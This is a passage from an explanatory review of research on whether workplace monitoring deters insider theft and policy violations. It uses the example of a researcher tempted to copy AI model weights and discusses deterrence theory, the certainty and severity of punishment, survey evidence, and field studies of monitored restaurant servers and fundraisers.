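# The deterrent effect of workplace monitoring on insider misconduct

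## What it means for monitoring to deter

Workplace monitoring means that an employer, or someone acting for it, records or checks what staff do. Examples range from till records in a restaurant to keystroke logs on a government network. Employers use monitoring partly to catch staff who steal or break the rules and partly to discourage staff from trying, which is called deterrence. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research agency of the US Department of Justice, defines deterrence as "the crime prevention effects of the threat of punishment" and treats it as a theory of choice, in which a person weighs what they could gain from an act against what they could lose.

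Suppose a researcher at an AI company is thinking about copying the company's newest model and taking it to a competitor. When she connects to the server that holds the model, the company keeps a session recording, a stored replay of every command she types and every file she opens. She agreed to this in writing when she got her access, and a banner reminds her of it at each login. If the recording deters her, it does so by changing what she expects to happen to her afterwards, since the copy command still works and her permissions are the same.

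An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses a wider definition that includes people who used to have access, and it counts unintentional harm as part of the insider threat. Accidents matter to a security team, but nobody weighs the risk of punishment before having one, so the useful category for studying deterrence is misconduct, meaning theft or deliberate violation of policy by an insider.

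Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), call them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work. Weights are also unusually easy to monitor. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas the know-how behind them is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. A session recording on the right server would capture the copying of weights fairly well, but it would miss a conversation outside the office about how the company trained them.

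Known monitoring is monitoring that the employer has told staff about. US agencies that handle classified information are one example. Under the standards in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), these agencies log keystrokes, capture screens and the full content of email and chat, and set automatic triggers for suspicious activity. Staff with clearances sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring and accepting that the agency could use the results against them, and login banners repeat the message. The guide recommends that only a few people know the details of the triggers, excluding even the IT staff who install the software, so employees know they are monitored without knowing what would prompt an analyst to look.

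### Five ways a recording can lower losses

Monitoring deters misconduct when a person refrains from it because they fear getting caught and facing the consequences. For example, a researcher might think about copying a model's weights, then decide against it because she remembers that her session is recorded and can be replayed. Her session that day looks like anyone else's, which is a large part of why deterrence is hard to study.

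If she goes ahead, the recording can still help if someone detects the theft in time. For example, a program might flag an unusually large transfer so that a security engineer can cut the connection before it finishes. There may be little time to do this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. A reviewer who watches the recording the next morning can discover the theft but is too late to prevent it.

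The next morning's review can still prevent later theft by leading to her removal. Suppose the reviewer finds that she copied something smaller, such as a confidential set of test questions, and the company withdraws her access and dismisses her. She then can't take the weights next month, even if she still wants to. Criminologists call this incapacitation when a prison does it. Removal does nothing about what she has already taken.

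A selection effect is a fall in misconduct that happens because dishonest staff leave or never join, not because anyone behaves differently. For example, a researcher planning misconduct might find that new controls get in her way and move to a company with looser ones. Her old employer's losses would fall, but total losses across the industry might not.

Finally, the recording can serve as evidence. If an insider copies a model's weights and disappears, the replay can show what she took and when, which helps prosecutors, supports a lawsuit, and lets engineers work out which model was stolen and which passwords to change. Legal consequences can come long after the theft, as they did for the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages on Google's AI chips and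 data-centre software to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Any logs Google kept did not stop those uploads. He was indicted in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. In August a judge acquitted him of the espionage charges but upheld the conviction for trade-secret theft, as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

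Civil suits use evidence in a similar way. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company X.AI sued a former researcher, alleging that he had admitted in writing, once confronted, to taking secrets about its Grok model (Bloomberg Government, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025). A court can award damages for a copied file, but it can't ensure that every copy is deleted.

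Suppose the company had installed the recorder without telling anyone. The engineer could still cut the transfer, the company could still dismiss the researcher, and the replay would still exist as evidence, whether or not a court would admit a covert recording. Selection usually depends on people knowing about the monitoring and leaving because of it, but a thief whose transfers keep failing for reasons she can't work out also has less reason to stay.

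Deterrence is the only one of the five that can't work covertly, because a recorder can't influence the researcher's decision if she doesn't know about it. A banner announcing monitoring that doesn't exist could deter her just as well as a working recorder, for as long as she believed it. In practice, secret monitoring soon becomes partly known, because colleagues start to suspect it after the first unexplained dismissal.

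### General and specific deterrence

The word "deterrence" covers two effects that require different evidence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, distinguishes general deterrence, where the threat of punishment discourages people from offending, from specific deterrence, where the experience of punishment changes what the punished person does next. At the AI company, general deterrence acts on every researcher who has read the banner. Specific deterrence would act on a researcher who copied the test questions, got a formal warning, kept her access, and is now more reluctant to break the rules again. If the company dismisses her instead, removal replaces specific deterrence, at least on the company's own servers.

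Specific deterrence has a poor record in imprisonment, the setting where researchers have studied it most. Nagin and his co-authors reviewed the research and found that imprisonment had no effect on later offending, or slightly increased it, compared with penalties outside prison. NIJ suggests this could be because prisoners learn better methods from one another and because time inside may make them less afraid of going back. The result applies only weakly to offices, since a written warning is very unlike a prison term, but it still makes it unsafe to assume that people come out of a disciplinary process more honest.

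Nagin also observes that incapacitation and specific deterrence only come into play once general deterrence has failed. How much this matters depends on the size of a single act. A restaurant can survive a waiter who pockets the price of a few drinks before the manager notices, and it can then warn him or fire him. If the first act is a complete copy of the weights, a company gains little from influencing the thief's second. For weights, then, nearly all of the value has to come from general deterrence, from selection, or from catching the copying while it is under way. (Whether a threat works through the likelihood of getting caught or through the size of the penalty is a further issue, on which the criminological evidence strongly favours likelihood.)

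### Why incident counts mislead

The obvious way to check whether monitoring deters is to count incidents before and after it starts. The trouble is that a company only counts the incidents it finds. If staff commit *M* acts of misconduct in a year and the company detects a share *d* of them, the number on record is

$$R = M \times d$$

New monitoring is supposed to lower *M*, but it also raises *d*, often by design. In an invented example, staff commit 40 violations a year before the recorder, and the company finds 10% of them, so it records 4. Afterwards, staff commit 20 violations a year and the company finds half of them, so it records 10. A manager who judged the recorder by the incident report would wrongly conclude that it had made staff behave worse, because recorded violations rose by 150% while actual violations fell by 50%.

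Recorded violations can also fall without any deterrence. Staff may keep committing 40 violations but move them to personal phones, where the company finds only 5% of them, so the recorded number drops from 4 to 2. The same drop could occur if reviewers got bored and stopped opening the replays, or if a couple of prolific thieves left. Companies also tend to buy monitoring after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whether or not they buy it.

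Criminologists ran into a version of this problem with arrests. Places with higher arrest rates have lower reported crime. Levitt noted in *Why Do Increased Arrest Rates Appear to Reduce Crime* that this pattern is equally consistent with deterrence and incapacitation, and that errors in the crime figures could also produce it. An arrest rate is arrests divided by reported crimes, so overcounting a city's crimes raises its crime rate and lowers its arrest rate.

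Levitt separated deterrence from incapacitation by looking at what happened to *other* crimes. When police arrest more burglars, incapacitation should reduce car theft too, because some burglars also steal cars, whereas deterrence should increase it as criminals switch crimes. He found that deterrence appeared to matter more, particularly for property crime. An employer could similarly check whether expense fraud falls along with violations on the recorded server, which would suggest removal or selection. The inference is weaker in an office, though, because staff who overestimate how much the company records might behave better everywhere out of fear.

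Nagin explains that deterrence research in the 1960s and 1970s compared crime and punishment across US states at a single time, so it could not show whether punishment was affecting crime or the reverse. Comparisons of monitored and unmonitored companies can have the same problem, because a company with more theft has more reason to monitor.

Collections of insider cases include only people who went ahead, so they can show how deterrence fails but not how often it succeeds. A clean record is nearly as uninformative when the act is very rare. Suppose that, without recording, someone at a company would try to steal its model weights once every ten years on average. The chance of three years without an attempt would be about 74% if recording deterred nobody and about 86% if it halved the rate of attempts. Those chances are so close that three years without an attempt is very little evidence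 either way.

### What a convincing test needs

A test that could settle whether monitoring deters misconduct needs a comparison group of similar staff, observed over the same months, whom the employer has not yet started to monitor. It also needs a measure of misconduct that does not come from the monitoring system. A shop can count its stock, for example, and an AI company could plant decoy files and log access to them separately, using the same method before and after it installs a session recorder. Researchers also have to follow the same people over time, because otherwise they can't tell whether misconduct changed because staff behaved differently or because different people were working there.

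*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) comes close to this with data from 392 American restaurants in five chains. The restaurants adopted software that sent managers a weekly report of suspicious transactions by individual servers. The vendor's installation team travelled the country on a schedule that seems unrelated to how much theft each restaurant had, so restaurants still waiting for the software could be compared with those that already had it.

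To separate changed behaviour from selection, Pierce and colleagues estimated the change in theft twice, comparing each restaurant with its own past and then each worker with their own past. Flagged theft fell by five or six cents per hour worked on both estimates. If the fall had come from thieves leaving, the worker-level estimate should have been close to zero. Servers with a history of theft did leave at a higher rate, but this selection effect did not drive the fall. Most of them did not leave just after a report naming them, which suggests that they quit rather than being fired. The draft of *Cleaning House* attributes the whole reduction to changed behaviour, while the abstract of the published version says "primarily".

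The measure of theft is the weaker part of the study. It came from the software being tested, although the researchers could apply it to the period before managers saw any reports, so they wouldn't mistake a change in detection for a change in theft. But the software flagged only theft too blatant for a server to explain away, which Pierce and colleagues call the "tip of the theft iceberg". A server who worked out what triggered an alert could have switched to subtler methods and appeared to have stopped stealing. Revenue, which doesn't depend on the alerts, rose by far more than flagged theft fell. A lot of hidden theft might have stopped, or servers who could no longer steal might have worked harder for tips.

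Even a clean result of this kind would not separate general from specific deterrence, since some servers may have changed because they feared the reports and others because a manager had already spoken to them. The most direct way to isolate the threat would be to record everybody and tell only a randomly chosen half. Detection, removal and evidence would then be available in both groups, so an early difference in behaviour, before word spread, would come from knowing about the recording. Notice laws and ordinary decency will rule this out for many employers. It is easier to defend telling everyone about the recording and randomly varying how often they are reminded, but that would only measure the effect of extra reminders.

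## Certainty and severity of punishment

The threat of punishment depends on the chance of getting caught and the severity of the penalty. Cesare Beccaria, the eighteenth-century Italian philosopher who helped found deterrence theory, thought the chance mattered more. "The certainty of punishment even if moderate will always make a stronger impression," he wrote, in a passage that Nagin quotes. Employers can raise certainty by recording sessions and having people review the recordings, which costs money every month. A harsher clause in the employment contract raises severity and costs almost nothing, but if Beccaria is right, it will deter less.

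### Becker's model of crime as a choice

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker turned the weighing of gains against losses into a calculation. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, set out a simple version in which committing a crime is like buying a lottery ticket. With probability *p* the person gets caught and punished, and otherwise they get away with it. They commit the crime if

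$$p\,U_{\text{caught}} + (1-p)\,U_{\text{free}} > U_{\text{refrain}}$$

where *U* is utility, meaning how good or bad an outcome is for that person. More certainty puts more weight on the bad outcome, and more severity makes the bad outcome worse. Utilities differ between people, so a small increase in either changes the minds only of those who were close to indifferent.

Whether certainty or severity deters more depends on a person's attitude to risk. A 5% chance of losing 200 and a 10% chance of losing 100 both carry an average loss of 10. A risk-neutral person cares only about that average, so the two threats deter them equally. A risk-averse person fears the rare large loss more, while a risk-seeking person fears the more frequent small one, because the rare one leaves a 95% chance of losing nothing.

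The general condition takes a little algebra. Suppose the penalty is a sum *f*, and the person would have wealth *Y* if they got away with the crime. Their expected utility from the crime is (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*) + *pU*(*Y* − *f*). Raising *p* by 1% lowers this by more than raising *f* by 1% does when

$$\frac{U(Y)-U(Y-f)}{f} > U'(Y-f)$$

A higher chance of getting caught exposes a person to the whole penalty more often, so its deterrent effect depends on the average harm from each unit of the penalty. A larger penalty only adds units at the end, so its effect depends on the harm from the last unit. Severity is therefore the better deterrent for risk-averse people, because each further loss hurts them more than the one before, while certainty is better for risk-seeking people, because each further loss hurts them less.

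Durlauf and Nagin show that if offenders are risk-averse, a government can reduce crime by lengthening sentences and lowering the chance of punishment, keeping the product of the two constant. The government also saves money on police and, because there are fewer offenders, on prisons. Becker therefore concluded that the best policy combines a low chance of punishment with long sentences, which is nearly the opposite of Beccaria's advice. He noted that certainty could deter more than severity in his model only if offenders were risk-seeking, which seems a strange assumption to make about salaried staff.

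### Costs that start with getting caught

The assumption is unnecessary if some of the cost doesn't depend on the formal penalty. Suppose an employee could sell a confidential customer list for $40,000 and has a 5% chance of getting caught. If caught, she pays a formal penalty of $200,000 and suffers an informal loss of $300,000 from losing her job and her reputation in the industry. She is risk-neutral and, for simplicity, keeps the $40,000 whether or not she is caught.

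| Change | Expected cost | Does a gain of 40 still pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% × (200 + 300) = 25 | Yes |
| Double the formal penalty | 5% × (400 + 300) = 35 | Yes |
| Double the chance of getting caught | 10% × (200 + 300) = 50 | No |

Suppose an employee would gain 40 from misconduct and has a 5% chance of getting caught. If caught, she faces a formal penalty of 200 and an informal loss of 300, since she loses her job and reputation whatever a court decides later. Her expected loss is 25. Doubling the chance of getting caught doubles that to 50, while doubling the formal penalty raises it only to 35 because the informal loss stays the same. To deter her through the formal penalty alone, the company would need one above 500, two and a half times the original. Raising the chance of getting caught to just above 8% would have the same effect. Without the informal loss, certainty would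 have no advantage, because the expected loss would start at 10 and doubling either the chance or the penalty would raise it to 20.

The example compares equal percentage changes, but these may not cost an employer the same amount. Doubling the chance of getting caught might mean hiring a second team of reviewers, while a lawyer can double a contractual penalty in a few hours. But employers can only make punishment so severe. They can dismiss someone, sue them and report them to the police, but the courts decide any further punishment, as in the prosecution of Linwei Ding.

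Nagin explains the evidence on crime in a similar way. Someone who is arrested may face the disapproval of friends and family and lose social and economic standing. These informal consequences can be far worse than the legal penalty, and an arrest can trigger them whatever the sentence. He therefore refines Beccaria's principle, arguing that the certainty of *apprehension* (getting caught) deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment that follows.

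The refinement is useful because "certainty of punishment" combines several probabilities, including the chance of arrest, of conviction after arrest, and of prison after conviction. Nagin points out that equal changes in these need not deter equally. In the example, suppose only half of the employees the company catches receive the formal penalty. The expected cost is then 5% × (300 + 100) = 20. If the company penalized everyone it caught, the expected cost would rise to 25. If it instead caught twice as many people and still penalized only half of them, the expected cost would rise to 40. A company that catches few thieves would therefore gain more from catching more of them than from winning every case.

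### Evidence from criminal punishment

Nagin bases his view of severity on five studies of imprisonment that he considers convincing. In one of them, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial of ways to get people to pay court-ordered fines. The threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay, an effect they called "the miracle of the cells". People threatened with jail who didn't pay were very likely to be jailed, so the threat combined high certainty with fairly low severity.

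California's "three strikes" law threatens 25 years or more in prison for a third serious or violent felony. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were similar in age, race and time already served, but those facing a third strike had arrest rates about 20% lower. Severity therefore did deter crime, but the effect was modest for such a large penalty, and Helland and Tabarrok estimated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crime it prevented would have.

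Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, moved gun cases against people with felony records to federal court, where sentences were much longer. Raphael and Ludwig compared adult homicide arrests in Richmond with juvenile ones, and gun homicides in Richmond with those in cities with similar earlier trends. They found no apparent deterrent effect.

The remaining two studies look at the age of majority, when young offenders move from juvenile courts to harsher adult ones. Lee and McCrary searched Florida crime histories for a sudden drop in offending at 18 and found a tiny one that chance could easily explain. Using a national survey of young people, Hjalmarsson found that young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of majority, but she found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

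Hjalmarsson's result is awkward for Beccaria's original principle, since the young men thought punishment had become more certain and apparently carried on as before. It fits Nagin's version better, because a birthday does not make the police more likely to catch anyone. (A change of five points may also be too small for its effects to show up in a survey.)

None of these studies varied the chance of getting caught, so they can show that extra severity does little but can't test the effect of extra certainty. The evidence for certainty comes mostly from policing. Durlauf and Nagin report that studies consistently associate a greater police presence with less crime. Some newer studies use sudden changes in police presence, such as those during terror alerts, to reduce the bias that arises because places with more crime hire more police.

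Durlauf and Nagin write that police reduce crime "presumably" because of the threat of arrest, and they call their policy conclusions tentative. A police officer on the street corner may also make a crime physically harder to carry out, whereas a session recorder doesn't block the copy command. The policing evidence supports the claim that certainty of punishment deters, but it probably overstates what an employer could gain by raising certainty alone.

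### Diminishing returns to severity

Nagin illustrates the evidence with two possible curves relating sentence length to crime. Both give the same crime rate when there is no sentence and at the current sentence length. One is a straight line, so each extra year prevents as much crime as the year before. The other drops steeply at first and then flattens, so adding a year to an already long sentence prevents very little. He thinks the second is closer to the truth, because short spells in jail got people to pay their fines, while adding years to long sentences had little or no effect.

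When each increase in severity deters less than the last, severity can matter a great deal overall even if increasing it further does not. This is also a second reason why certainty could deter more than severity in Becker's model. If the twentieth year in prison frightens people less than the average year does, raising the chance of serving all twenty years deters more than adding a twenty-first.

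Even certain detection deters people only if it leads to something unpleasant. Nagin notes that the researchers in the fines trial attributed its result to the threat of jail, when they could have attributed it to certainty. The consequences need not be draconian, he writes, but they have to be unpleasant enough to outweigh the temptation. A company that records every violation and never acts on one would teach its staff that getting caught is harmless. If workplace penalties follow the same curve, going from no consequences to likely dismissal should deter far more than adding a bigger damages claim to a dismissal.

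Researchers know less about the speed of punishment, the third element in classical deterrence theory. Nagin attributes this to speed being hard to measure and to the theory making no clear prediction about it. People would rather pay a fine later than sooner, but a person facing some other punishment might reasonably want to get it over with, and a prison sentence takes time to serve in any case.

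### What employees report about theft

The sociologists Richard Hollinger and John Clark studied the question in the workplace with a survey they ran in 1979 and 1980 and published in 1983. They sent anonymous questionnaires to staff at 47 American employers (shops, hospitals and electronics manufacturers), and 9,175 people replied, just over half of those contacted. About a third of them admitted to some theft in the past year. Most of it was minor, such as misusing a staff discount or taking hospital supplies.

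To measure certainty, Hollinger and Clark asked employees whether they believed they would be caught if they took something belonging to their employer. To measure severity, they asked how management would most likely react to each kind of theft, with answers running from a reward, through doing nothing, a reprimand and dismissal, to calling the police. The counts they published give these shares of employees reporting above-average theft for their industry:

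| | Expects a heavier penalty | Expects a lighter penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Expects to get caught | 15% | 24% |
| Doesn't expect to get caught | 39% | 51% |

Employees who expected to be caught stole less, as did those who expected a severe penalty, but the expectation of being caught made the bigger difference. Employees who expected to be caught and treated lightly stole less than those who expected a heavy penalty but thought they would probably avoid it. Doubting that they would be caught raised the odds of above-average theft about 3.5 times, and expecting a lighter penalty raised them about 1.9 times.

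In Becker's model, a penalty should matter more to people who expect to face it, yet the gap between the two penalty columns is 9 percentage points among those who expected to get caught and 12 points among those who didn't. The questions were crude, and "not very true" could mean a 20% chance of getting caught to one person and a 2% chance to another. Even so, the pattern suggests that expecting a heavy penalty may partly reflect something else, such as working for a manager who takes theft seriously.

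Both beliefs made less difference to employees aged 25 and under. In Hollinger and Clark's final statistical model, doubting that they would get caught raised younger employees' odds of above-average theft about 2.6 times, compared with 3.5 times for older staff. Expecting a lighter penalty raised the odds 1.4 times for younger employees and 1.9 times for older staff. Hollinger and Clark suggest that younger staff had less to lose because they had lower pay and fewer dependants, could replace their jobs more easily, and had colleagues who were less likely to disapprove. In the worked example, this would lower the 300 for informal loss, giving the person less reason to fear getting caught.

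### What computer users say they would do

Surveys about computer misuse often suggest that the severity of punishment deters more than its certainty. In *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. They expected that staff who knew about security policies, security training and computer monitoring would think punishment more certain and more severe, and would therefore be less willing to misuse company systems. All three practices appeared to deter misuse, which lends some support to monitoring that staff know about. But perceived severity was more effective than perceived certainty, and the effects varied with how moral the respondents were.

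Cheng, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the violation of IS security policy in organizations*, surveyed 185 employees and found that the perceived severity of punishment significantly affected intentions to break security policy, while its perceived certainty did not. *Do it or else* reports the same pattern at an organisation with a strong security programme.

Results in the wider literature are mixed. *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research* (Siponen, Soliman and Vance, 2022) reviewed 67 empirical studies of whether sanctions affect security behaviour. Twenty-six supported deterrence, 27 supported it in part and 14 did not support it. Some found an effect of severity alone and others an effect of certainty alone. In one, employees who expected harsher punishment were less willing to comply. Counting significant results exaggerates the disagreement,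 because two studies can find similar effects even when only one is statistically significant.

A meta-analysis avoids this by pooling effect sizes. In 2019, Trang and Brendel pooled 35 studies with 10,547 observations in total, correcting for measurement error. The table gives the correlation between each belief and compliance with security policy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The first row covers only formal sanctions, and the others combine formal and informal ones.

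| Studies pooled | Severity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Non-malicious behaviour | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| At least partly malicious behaviour | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Respondents' own situation | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Hypothetical scenarios | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Compliance correlates slightly more strongly with the perceived certainty of punishment (0.33) than with its perceived severity (0.29), but the difference is within the margin of error. Neither belief predicts compliance well, since certainty accounts for about 11% of the variation and severity for about 8%. Perceived speed of punishment had the weakest correlation (0.22), based on only four studies. The correlation for certainty was stronger in countries where people readily accept unequal power (0.56) than in countries where they don't, such as the United States (0.29).

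In *Seeing the forest and the trees*, Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy (2017) combined 25 studies of policy compliance and found a relatively weak link between compliance and rewards and punishment. A later version covered 95 papers and criticised much of the research for its weak theoretical framing.

The row on partly malicious behaviour is the most relevant to theft by insiders and gives the most support to severity. It isn't independent support for D'Arcy and colleagues, though, because that group includes their survey and the survey of 185 employees. Trang and Brendel also found only one study of clearly malicious behaviour, so they merged it with studies of behaviour such as unauthorised access, although an employee who looks at a file without permission may have little in common with one who sells it.

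### Why the surveys disagree

D'Arcy and Herath (2011) reviewed the contradictory findings and suggested that they come from differences in method and in the people and situations studied. Part of the disagreement is probably statistical. People who think they would get caught also tend to think the punishment would be harsh. In *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey on patient privacy, the two beliefs had a correlation of 0.71. When researchers put two such closely correlated beliefs into one regression, the slightly better predictor can appear to have most of the effect.

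The numbers from D'Arcy and colleagues show how large this effect could be. In their sample, according to Trang and Brendel's data, the correlation with intended misuse was −0.33 for severity and −0.26 for certainty. In a sample of 269, chance could plausibly produce that gap. Now assume that the two beliefs had a correlation of 0.7 with each other, about the same as in the medical records survey. The standardised regression weights would be

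$$\beta_{\text{severity}} = \frac{-0.33 + 0.7 \times 0.26}{1 - 0.7^2} \approx -0.29$$

$$\beta_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{-0.26 + 0.7 \times 0.33}{1 - 0.7^2} \approx -0.06$$

The modest difference between severity and certainty has become fivefold, making certainty look almost irrelevant. The survey of 185 employees has the same pattern, with correlations of −0.53 for severity and −0.42 for certainty. Figures like these don't justify the conclusion that only severity matters.

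Researchers also mean different things by certainty. Hollinger and Clark asked about getting caught. Trang and Brendel define certainty as the perceived probability of punishment *once* caught, and some researchers have asked employees how likely a formal sanction would be if management learned of a violation. Nagin considers this less important than the chance of getting caught, so a weak result for it is little evidence about monitoring. Severity questions can be just as confusing. Trang and Brendel's example, from the survey of 185 employees, is whether the respondent would probably be sanctioned, which sounds like a question about certainty.

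Little variation in perceived certainty is a less convincing explanation for severity being the stronger predictor. If nearly everyone in a sample expects to get caught, the few differences that remain can't predict much. Halving the spread of a belief would cut a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.28. But this explains the result only if answers on certainty vary less than answers on severity. That might be true of the organisation in *Do it or else*, where a strong security programme could have persuaded almost everyone that they would get caught. In the medical records survey, the two sets of answers varied by almost the same amount, with standard deviations of 0.80 for certainty and 0.84 for severity, and certainty had the slightly higher correlation with intended compliance (0.59 against 0.55).

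Hypothetical scenarios may make severity look more important relative to certainty. In a scenario study, employees read about someone breaking a rule and say whether they would do the same. They can imagine being fired more easily than they can judge how often a fictional company checks its logs. Consistent with this explanation, Trang and Brendel's table shows a larger effect for severity in the scenario studies and for certainty in the others, but neither effect differed significantly between the two kinds of study. Scenarios might also account for the result on malicious behaviour. Trang and Brendel coded seven of the twelve studies of malicious behaviour as using scenarios, compared with five of the other twenty-five.

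Many of the studies that didn't use scenarios still asked people what they intended to do in their own jobs, and people can easily state intentions they won't act on. Someone who wants to look like a good employee may report both that punishment is harsh and that they would never break a rule. This would create a correlation between perceived severity and intended compliance even if punishment deterred no one. Of the 84 articles that Siponen and colleagues reviewed, only one was a field experiment on how punishment affected actual violations. It found that employees punished for falling for a phishing email learned not to do it again, but falling for such an email is more a matter of carelessness than misconduct.

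Hollinger and Clark asked about past behavior, which creates a different problem because getting away with theft can make it seem less risky. Suppose 100 employees all start the year thinking they would probably get caught stealing. Thirty steal anyway, are not caught, and conclude that the risk is low. A survey in December would find that the 30 who had stolen thought the risk was low and the other 70 did not. This would look like very strong deterrence, even though differences in fear did not affect who stole.

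This bias should inflate the apparent effect of certainty more than that of severity, because a thief who gets away with it learns about the chance of getting caught but not about the penalty. Certainty's larger apparent effect in Hollinger and Clark's survey is therefore probably partly spurious. Asking about future intentions reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, since people who got away with something last year may also plan to do it again.

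Paternoster and Iovanni, in *The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Severity*, addressed the timing problem with panel data, which follow the same people over time, so that beliefs are measured before behaviour. They were re-examining a claim, based on past offences, that severity deters people who expect to get caught. Siponen and colleagues add that employees' beliefs about punishment keep changing with experience, which a single survey can't capture. Measuring theft without relying on employees' own reports would avoid most of these difficulties. The restaurant study did this and found that theft fell although dismissals were rare.

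## What field studies of monitored staff found

Researchers can measure misconduct directly from till records, follow-up calls to customers or system logs. Few such studies exist because they need an employer willing to share evidence of its own losses. The strongest come from chain restaurants, a telephone fundraising company and a hospital. In all three settings, employers treated some staff differently from similar colleagues, which gave researchers a comparison group.

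### Theft reports in restaurants

Servers in American chain restaurants can steal through the till in several ways. In the most common method that Pierce and colleagues studied, the server takes payment for a drink, then moves that drink on the computer to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing. Both customers pay, but the restaurant records only one sale, and the server keeps the difference. Servers can also cancel an item as a mistake, or mark it as free, after the customer has paid for it.

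The monitoring software searched for these patterns and flagged an average of $108 of theft per restaurant per week, against revenue of nearly $44,000. After a restaurant installed it, flagged theft fell by about $24 a week, or 22%. The fall was only $7 a week in the first month but $48 in the third, whereas a novelty effect would have faded. (Some restaurants had no third month of data, so part of the growth could come from comparing different restaurants.)

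These figures come from the 2013 draft. Pierce and colleagues published a version in 2015 with more cautious conclusions and no effect sizes in the abstract. In the draft they called employee misconduct "primarily a result of managerial policies", while in the published abstract they write only that it is "not solely" a matter of individual ethics. They also consider more explanations for the rise in revenue, including that servers may have thought managers were watching them more closely in general.

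To estimate the effect on theft, they used a difference-in-differences model:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta T_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*Y* is the flagged theft at restaurant *i* in week *t*. α is the restaurant's usual level of theft, γ is the effect of anything that affected every restaurant that week, such as a holiday, and ε is chance variation. *T* is 1 once the software is running and 0 before, so β is the change in theft once the software is running, after allowing for differences between restaurants and between weeks.

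The two estimates that separate changed behaviour from selection come from a similar model of individual servers, run once with a usual level of theft for each restaurant and once with a usual level for each server. Suppose one server steals $20 a week and her colleagues steal nothing. If she quits and an honest server replaces her, theft at the restaurant falls by $20, but only the model with restaurant levels would show the fall, because she has no weeks after the installation and her replacement has none before it. If she stays and stops stealing, both models would show it. The gap between the two estimates therefore measures selection, and it was close to zero. With 15 to 20 servers each working about 22 hours a week, the fall of five or six cents an hour comes to between $17 and $26 a week per restaurant, close to the whole $24.

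In interviews, most managers were reluctant to fire the servers named in the weekly reports, because training a new server is expensive and they would have had to replace a large part of their staff. Some avoided even confronting a thief, since an accusation could cause resentment. Instead, most seem to have told staff about the software, in casual conversation or in an announcement. This makes deterrence a plausible explanation for the fall, although the researchers had no record of what each manager told staff.

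Before the installation, the software's rules would have flagged 4,034 of the 22,150 servers and bartenders for theft at least once. These workers became more likely to leave after the installation, while the others became less likely to. Since the departures weren't concentrated in the two weeks after a report, Pierce and colleagues concluded that most of the flagged workers who left had quit rather than been fired, probably because the job paid less without the theft and other restaurants had no such software.

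That conclusion is reasonable but uncertain. A manager who waited a month before firing someone would produce the same pattern. The increase in departures also depends on the statistical model. When the researchers accounted for differences in underlying turnover between restaurants, known thieves became less likely to leave after the installation, although they still left at a higher rate than other workers.

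Two further checks supported the main result. When the vendor began sending managers the theft reports, it also began sending them a productivity ranking of servers, and the ranking alone could have changed behaviour. But bartenders, whom the vendor did not rank, showed similar improvements, although the estimate of their fall in theft was imprecise. Pierce and colleagues also randomly reassigned the installation dates among restaurants 60 times and almost never found an effect using these false dates.

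Every restaurant eventually installed the software, so few unmonitored restaurants remained near the end of the data. For that period, the model partly compares new adopters with earlier adopters, where theft was still falling, which would make the software look less effective than it was. Consistent with this, most of the estimated effects grew when the researchers dropped the final weeks.

Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%, which could mean that hidden theft also stopped. Drink sales rose by 10.5%. But hourly revenue per server rose by only $1.05 to $2.69, or about $350 to $1,200 a week for 15 to 20 servers. The rest of the increase presumably came with longer hours, since servers with no record of theft worked 2.25 more hours each week. Theft-monitoring software seems unlikely to bring in that much extra trade, so the 7% increase is weak evidence that hidden theft stopped.

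The biggest gap in the study is that it did not measure theft outside the till. Pierce and colleagues had no data on stock, so they could not tell whether servers who stopped pocketing cash started taking bottles home instead. They point out that monitoring has shifted corruption elsewhere in other cases, such as audits of Indonesian road projects.

### Fundraisers who noticed the checks had stopped

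*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analysed an experiment in which a telephone fundraising company came close to monitoring all its staff and varying only what they knew about it. The company paid callers more for securing more pledges, and paid them before the donors' money arrived, so a caller could profit by inventing a pledge. To discourage this, head office phoned back a sample of the supposed donors, reported the results to callers and supervisors each week, and deducted bad pledges from callers' pay. Callers learned about these checks when they joined, but the company didn't tell them how many pledges it checked. It could dismiss callers with an unusually large number of bad pledges, but a few bad pledges led only to the deduction.

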